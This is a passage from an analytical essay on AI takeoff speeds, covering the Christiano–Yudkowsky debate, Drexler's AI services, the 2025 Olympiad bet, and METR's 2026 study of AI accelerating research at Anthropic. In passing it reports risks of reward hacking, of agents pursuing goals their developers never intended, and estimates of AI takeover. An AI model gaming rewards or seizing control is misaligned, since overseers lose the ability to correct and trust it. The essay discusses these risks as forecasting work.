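Another argument for a jump is that general intelligence depends on some missing insight, or "secret sauce". Christiano replied that technologies have rarely depended on such an insight, and that earlier AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. A related idea is that a system above some threshold of universality can go on learning anything. He expected developers to cross any such threshold early, with systems still too weak to transform anything, because universality is useful and they would accept a more expensive or slower system to get it.

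Christiano argued similarly that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it, and will already have sped up the research by the time the great one arrives. He also did not expect a leap when the last human leaves a process, because by then humans would be improving the output only modestly.

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, Christiano still thought there was about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

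### A resemblance to Burkhead

Burkhead and Christiano both expected precursors and no sudden break, and both asked people to judge AI or nanotechnology by what usually happens with technology, but their reasons differ. Burkhead's case depends on a make-anything machine being as complex as an economy, and on any mind that could run the machine wanting a wage. Christiano's case would hold even if both claims were false, because a simple AI that works for nothing still has a slightly worse predecessor, and somebody still wants the profits from it. Free labour strengthens his second premise, since an unpaid worker is worth deploying even when it isn't very good. In 1999 Sandberg remarked that if somebody has a technology, many others are probably close to it, which is nearer to Christiano's reasoning than either of Burkhead's two arguments.

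There is no sign that Christiano knew of Burkhead. The forerunner he discussed was Hanson, whom he considered a central example of a slow-takeoff proponent. But he disagreed with many of Hanson's detailed claims, such as those about things being messy and having lots of parts, and said they distracted from the strongest part of the argument. Burkhead could have influenced Christiano indirectly through Hanson, but Hanson's own debt to Burkhead is unproven, so the evidence shows only a resemblance between Christiano's views and Burkhead's.

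### Yudkowsky's reply

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay in a chat channel, and the two then argued there directly. Yudkowsky granted that every invention has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the effect. He knew of no cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and carried a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none flew at a fifth of its speed.

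Yudkowsky thought Christiano had explained away the evidence from chimps too quickly. Evolution selected humans for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains could later build nuclear plants. So for some possible minds, a small change in design adds a great deal of general ability. He accepted that the path might look somewhat different when developers aim at generality, but he saw no reason to be confident that it would be smooth. His argument seems right, but it shows only that such a jump could happen again, and Christiano had explained why it need not.

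He was harsher about self-improvement, which he compared to a nuclear pile. Let *k* be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. At *k* = 0.999, one fission sets off a chain of about 1,000 before the chain dies out. At *k* = 1.001, the expected number grows without limit. Because a tiny change in design can change the result so much, "mediocre" self-improvement might come five days before the great kind, not five years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* objects that AI has no equivalent of neutron loss, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is already past the threshold. Another difficulty is that the reaction needs about 693 generations to double at *k* = 1.001. This looks sudden in a pile because each generation takes a small fraction of a second, but the two men disagreed about how long a generation of AI research takes.

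Christiano proposed looking for the point at which AI makes the whole field of AI research, bottlenecks included, go twice as fast. Successive doublings might take 12 months, then six, then three, and so on, which would fit them all within two years, so the takeoff he described was still fast. But he thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and he saw no reason for this to happen only once AI was already doubling in ten seconds. If a system could explode in a day, then a system built years earlier could have exploded in a month, and would have done so first.

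Yudkowsky also rejected world output as a measure. He thought a short period of better AI would hardly affect it, because regulation and slow adoption hold the economy back more than a shortage of cleverness does. People could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the time went into getting permission to sell it. He expected growth to stay near its usual rate until everybody suddenly died. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also criticises the measure, because people may lose their chance to affect the outcome before growth speeds up. Christiano thought it improbable that every country would refuse to build factories, solar panels and robots. But he conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities and then one day changed their minds.

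The underlying disagreement seems to be about how thoroughly investors search. Yudkowsky's favourite recent example of a leap was AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that beat the world's best Go players. Christiano said that such leaps happen when a field passes from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and that they would be rare once companies were spending trillions of dollars on AI. He added that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of money in a field doesn't show whether anybody is spending it on the right design. He said that the Wright Flyer was a tiny part of all research on travelling machines, and that somebody could put $1 billion into the path that matters before anybody else had put in $100 million.

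### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because Yudkowsky's world looks much like Christiano's until shortly before the end. In November 2021 they found a modest disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems for pre-university students. Christiano set out the terms a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of an existing challenge for AI systems. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Yudkowsky's figure was for the technical ability existing by the end of 2025, because he didn't want the outcome to depend on a rule about publishing the code. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which his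 rule normally took to be the sixth.

The winner would gain credit as a forecaster. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, since log₂(16/8) = 1. If not, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI had not officially entered, as The Star's *Google AI system wins gold medal in International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) noted, but it reported a similar score on the same questions. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the test consisted of two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet. Both systems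 solved five problems and missed the sixth. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one party to the bet, apparently Christiano, had promised to concede if such a result was credibly and publicly announced. A later comment under Christiano's post says that he confirmed the outcome.

Yudkowsky therefore won, but he had also thought gold unlikely. Christiano had written in advance that losing should raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That change in odds, from 3:7 to 1:1, implies that gold was about 2.3 times as likely in a hard-takeoff world as in a continuous one. He had also said that he would update somewhat less if the AI won in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He had warned that the bet would provide little evidence about progress in crowded fields, because few people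 had invested in theorem proving.

Luck played a part too. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. The result is decent evidence that Christiano had underestimated how soon AI would be good at mathematics, but much weaker evidence about takeoff, because AI can develop an ability early and still develop it in small steps.

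### Drexler without the genie

Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about how a powerful AI would arrive. Drexler, whose genie machine Burkhead had attacked, had questioned whether it would be a single system. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from how people develop AI. Researchers choose designs, gather data, and train and test systems that do particular tasks. AI can take over these research jobs one after another. As it does, AI improves AI technology without any system having to rewrite itself. Drexler calls the end of this process comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that can together do any task people want, including developing new services.

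Each service can be better than any human at its job and still have a limited task, budget and time to finish. A translation service, for example, has to produce a good translation but doesn't need long-term plans. Drexler accepts that people may build agents, systems that pursue their own goals over long periods, but he thinks the services can provide general ability without them.

This comes close to Burkhead's first objection, that a genie machine would amount to an industrial economy. Drexler's versatile system of 2019 looks a lot like such an economy, with many specialised suppliers that use each other's output and no single mind in charge. But Drexler was writing about software, and nothing suggests he had Burkhead in mind.

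Drexler flatly contradicts Burkhead on wages. An AI service fits neither half of Burkhead's choice between programming a robot and paying it. Developers train the service once, and each use after that takes computing power and electricity. The customer may pay a fee, but it goes to the company that owns the service. Burkhead could answer that he had made an exception for software that makes no unsupervised decisions, and Drexler does keep people in charge of large decisions. For a skyscraper, one service might propose designs, others might check them for strength and cost, and the client would choose. If the client instead handed the whole project to one system, it would be more like Burkhead's contractor, but it still wouldn't seek payment unless somebody had designed it to.

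Burkhead had expected change to take decades without Genies. Drexler's services are not Genies in Burkhead's sense, since none of them needs the full range of human abilities, but they could still produce an intelligence explosion. Drexler argued that human oversight need not hold back rapid improvement in AI, because people can supervise what the services do in the world without taking part in every step of the research.

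## Testing the argument on software-based AI, 2023–2026

In 1999 no AI could do a programmer's job, so Burkhead and his critics had to argue from human workers and imaginary drones. By late 2026 AI agents were doing a good deal of skilled work, so his premises can be checked one at a time.

### Unpaid agents and their running costs

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Users give it instructions in ordinary language and often leave it to work. The strongest agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they receive no wage. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay the company $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own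 initiative.

An agent that plans and writes a day's worth of software is not an automaton, since it makes many unsupervised decisions that call for judgment. Burkhead's premise about wages therefore looks false as he stated it. His bracketed exception for agents with some other motive still applies, because developers train these systems to do what users ask. The systems aren't Genies in his full sense, since a Genie also has human sensorimotor ability.

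METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a "50% time horizon" for each model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as how long a task takes a human expert when the model has an even chance of completing it. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, so a model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in far less time. METR also thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert takes, because the people it timed had less context than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs. At the start of 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took people eight hours or more.

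An agent that succeeds half the time still requires human labour. Suppose it succeeds with probability *p*, somebody spends a fraction *c* of the job's normal time checking the result, and a person redoes the job whenever the agent fails. Human time per job then falls from 1 to *c* + (1 − *p*). If *p* is 50% and *c* is 10%, human time is 0.6, so people can complete about 1.7 times as many jobs. If *c* rises to 50%, the agent saves no time. If *p* is 95% and *c* is 10%, human time falls to 0.15 and people can complete nearly seven times as many jobs. Supervision does take human time, as Burkhead would have insisted, but the amount depends on the agent's reliability and the time spent checking, and both can improve.

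McCluskey's forecast that intelligence would cost little more than its hardware has held up better. Meta has released the weights of its Llama 3.1 model, the numbers that training produces, so anybody with suitable machines can run it. But McCluskey didn't consider what the hardware might cost if everybody wanted it. If a chip that rents for $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year, could one day run an AI as useful as a researcher paid $250,000, buyers would bid up the rent until chip makers caught up with demand. For a while, intelligence might cost nearly as much as the researcher, and the money would go to the chips' owners.

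The cost of an AI failing to follow instructions is harder to estimate. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects developers to make progress for a few model generations by fixing reward hacks, in which an AI earns a high score without doing the intended task. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. An agent that doesn't want a wage may still pursue something its developers never intended, which would be a worse problem than a demand for pay for anybody hoping to own a genie machine.

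### One model for many jobs

Burkhead thought that a machine able to make anything would have to contain an economy's worth of specialists. Software used to be somewhat like that, with separate programs for translation, chess and spelling. Developers now train a single large model on an enormous amount of text, and it can translate, write code, summarise contracts and explain chess openings.

In 1999 Hanson also pictured many separate parts, with no single program able to pass a Turing test until much later. In that test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Jones and Bergen ran such a test with undergraduates and online volunteers in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge held two five-minute text conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with an AI, and then chose which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the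 human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a young, introverted person. They picked LLaMa 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly more or less often than they picked the real people. GPT-4o, without a persona, got 21%, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%.

A single program passed the Turing test while software as a whole still could not do most human jobs, the reverse of the order Hanson expected. I would not draw much more from the test, because ELIZA outscored GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 scored only 36% without its persona.

 

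The breadth of work that one model can do is better evidence against Hanson's forecast than its skill at imitation.

A model with this breadth still depends on the wider economy. Millions of people wrote the text it learned from, and an agent relies on browsers, compilers and websites that other people built. In Hanson's terms, it is a box that trades. Its abilities also have gaps. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he says that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He considers it naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work.

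### Copies, chips and electricity

Copying a trained model requires no new factory, because the model is a file. Training takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company that has just finished training already has the machines to run a great many copies. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect developers to run millions of copies of a powerful system as soon as they have trained it. Burkhead's regress of factories applies to the chips and power stations that the copies need, but not to the copying itself.

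In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment hold back growth. A doubling in five years is about 15% a year, which is fast for heavy industry. But if AI could improve only as quickly as its electricity supply, Burkhead's gradual forecast would look reasonable.

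AI software that is easy to copy is also easy to steal. This affects whether one project could outgrow the world, because a leading project that refuses to share its discoveries may still have them stolen. In the Patel interview, Christiano argues that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

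### Better software on the same chips

In a software intelligence explosion, progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, without more or better chips. Better software lets the same data centre run more artificial researchers, or more capable ones, which then improve the software again. Nobody has to build a factory or wait for a shipment between rounds. Of everything in AI, this comes closest to Yudkowsky's idea of a technology that absorbs its own supply chain, though it absorbs only the research part of that chain.

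Whether the process speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of all the research ever done makes the software 2^*r* times as efficient, and AI does all the research at a rate proportional to that efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. At *r* = 2 this factor is about 0.71, so the doublings get faster, and in principle infinitely many of them would take only about 3.4 times as long as the first, though physical limits would end the process sooner. At *r* = 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing.

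The main objection is that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that final training runs took a minority of the company's research computing. If labour and experiments matter equally and the number of chips is fixed, research speed rises with the square root of labour. The factor above becomes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2), so acceleration requires *r* to exceed 2 instead of 1. More efficient software also reduces the computing power some experiments need, so the real threshold is probably between 1 and 2.

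The bottleneck could be tighter than this, because extra researchers may be little use without more chips. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), fitted two models to data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour could substitute for computing power. In the other, which allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, neither was much use without the other. The data fit either a software explosion or a severe bottleneck, depending on which model is right.

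### The evidence from Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team examined staffing, training compute, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

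Doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from more training compute and better software. If each used to supply half of the growth, doubling the total through software alone means tripling the rate of software progress. Cotra estimates the necessary increase at 2.5 to 3 times, or 2 to 3 after allowing for uncertainty about AI's share. Under the square-root rule, that requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Since ideas also get harder to find, she guesses the current figure is about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

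These numbers are already some evidence against the tightest bottlenecks. For instance, if research speed were the harmonic mean of labour and computing power, unlimited labour could only double it, which is the bottom of Cotra's range.

The evidence is hard for outsiders to check, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Lorica, the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

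This study sharply changed the views of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the group's forecasts had hardly moved. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (This fits METR's figures, since 80% of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of an effect that large by then had been less than 4%.

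All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods use data from Anthropic, so an error there would shift several of the dates together, which makes their agreement less convincing. Lifland and colleagues warn that staff may be too optimistic when they report their own speed-up.

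Other forecasters also give high odds but agree less on the date. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already put the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 above 60% (Clark 2026, *Import AI 455*). In a November debate (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than a 50% chance of an explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

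### Why factories would follow later

Burkhead's argument is strongest when applied to the physical world. Davidson and Hadshar expect an "industrial explosion", in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, to start after the intelligence explosion and go more slowly at first. Physical tasks are more varied than AI research, and data about them costs more to collect. Robots also improve more slowly than AI software. Davidson and Hadshar think AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robots take one to four years. Even with a perfect robot design, building millions of robots would take years.

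In the first stage, AI would direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better individual work could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again, for a total of about tenfold. Fully automated factories would come next. They imagine a whole set of factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than a robot copying itself. This is very close to Burkhead's answer to Brown. Nanotechnology would come last, and they refer readers to Drexler for it.

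Unlike Burkhead, Davidson and Hadshar give numerical estimates. An appendix to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces value equal to about half of its physical capital. At that rate the capital could double in about two years, and AI management might make this two to four times faster. A separate estimate assumes that a $100,000 robot does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would cost much more, which raises the estimate to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar also expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population, until doublings take only days or weeks. They admit that these are rough guesses, but the estimates show how an economy-sized system could start slowly and still end up growing extremely fast.

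The gap between software and industry helps explain a continuing disagreement. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suggests that many people who expect human-level AI soon, but worry little about it, think AI will take a long time to transform the physical world. She proposes measuring takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old pace, will fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers.

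### Christiano and Hanson on takeoff now

Christiano's forecasts are now alarming even by the standards of the people he used to argue with. He spoke to Patel in November 2026 as a private citizen, shortly after joining OpenAI's board. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, and put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him on his main short-term worry, that AI development is itself becoming automated. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants companies to stop their work on algorithms "right now".

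Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world a decade ago. He is right about the mechanism, but Christiano also expected weaker AI to transform the world first. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, world output would not yet have come close to doubling in four years. Christiano's formal definition might still hold, because factories and robots would lag behind and output could speed up later in the order he described. But by then the most important change would already have happened. Yudkowsky's complaint that output is a poor measure of takeoff looks stronger than it did in 2021.

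Hanson's timetable is much longer. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a 2023 recap in which he expects the world economy to enter a roughly decade-long transition sometime in the next few centuries, after which it might double every few months or faster. He notes that growth has been steady because most innovations are tiny compared with the world economy. METR's study doesn't settle whether AI research is an exception. Its figure is lower when other companies' models are included, which could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals, a small sign of the local takeoff Hanson doubts, or that the higher figure is partly noise.
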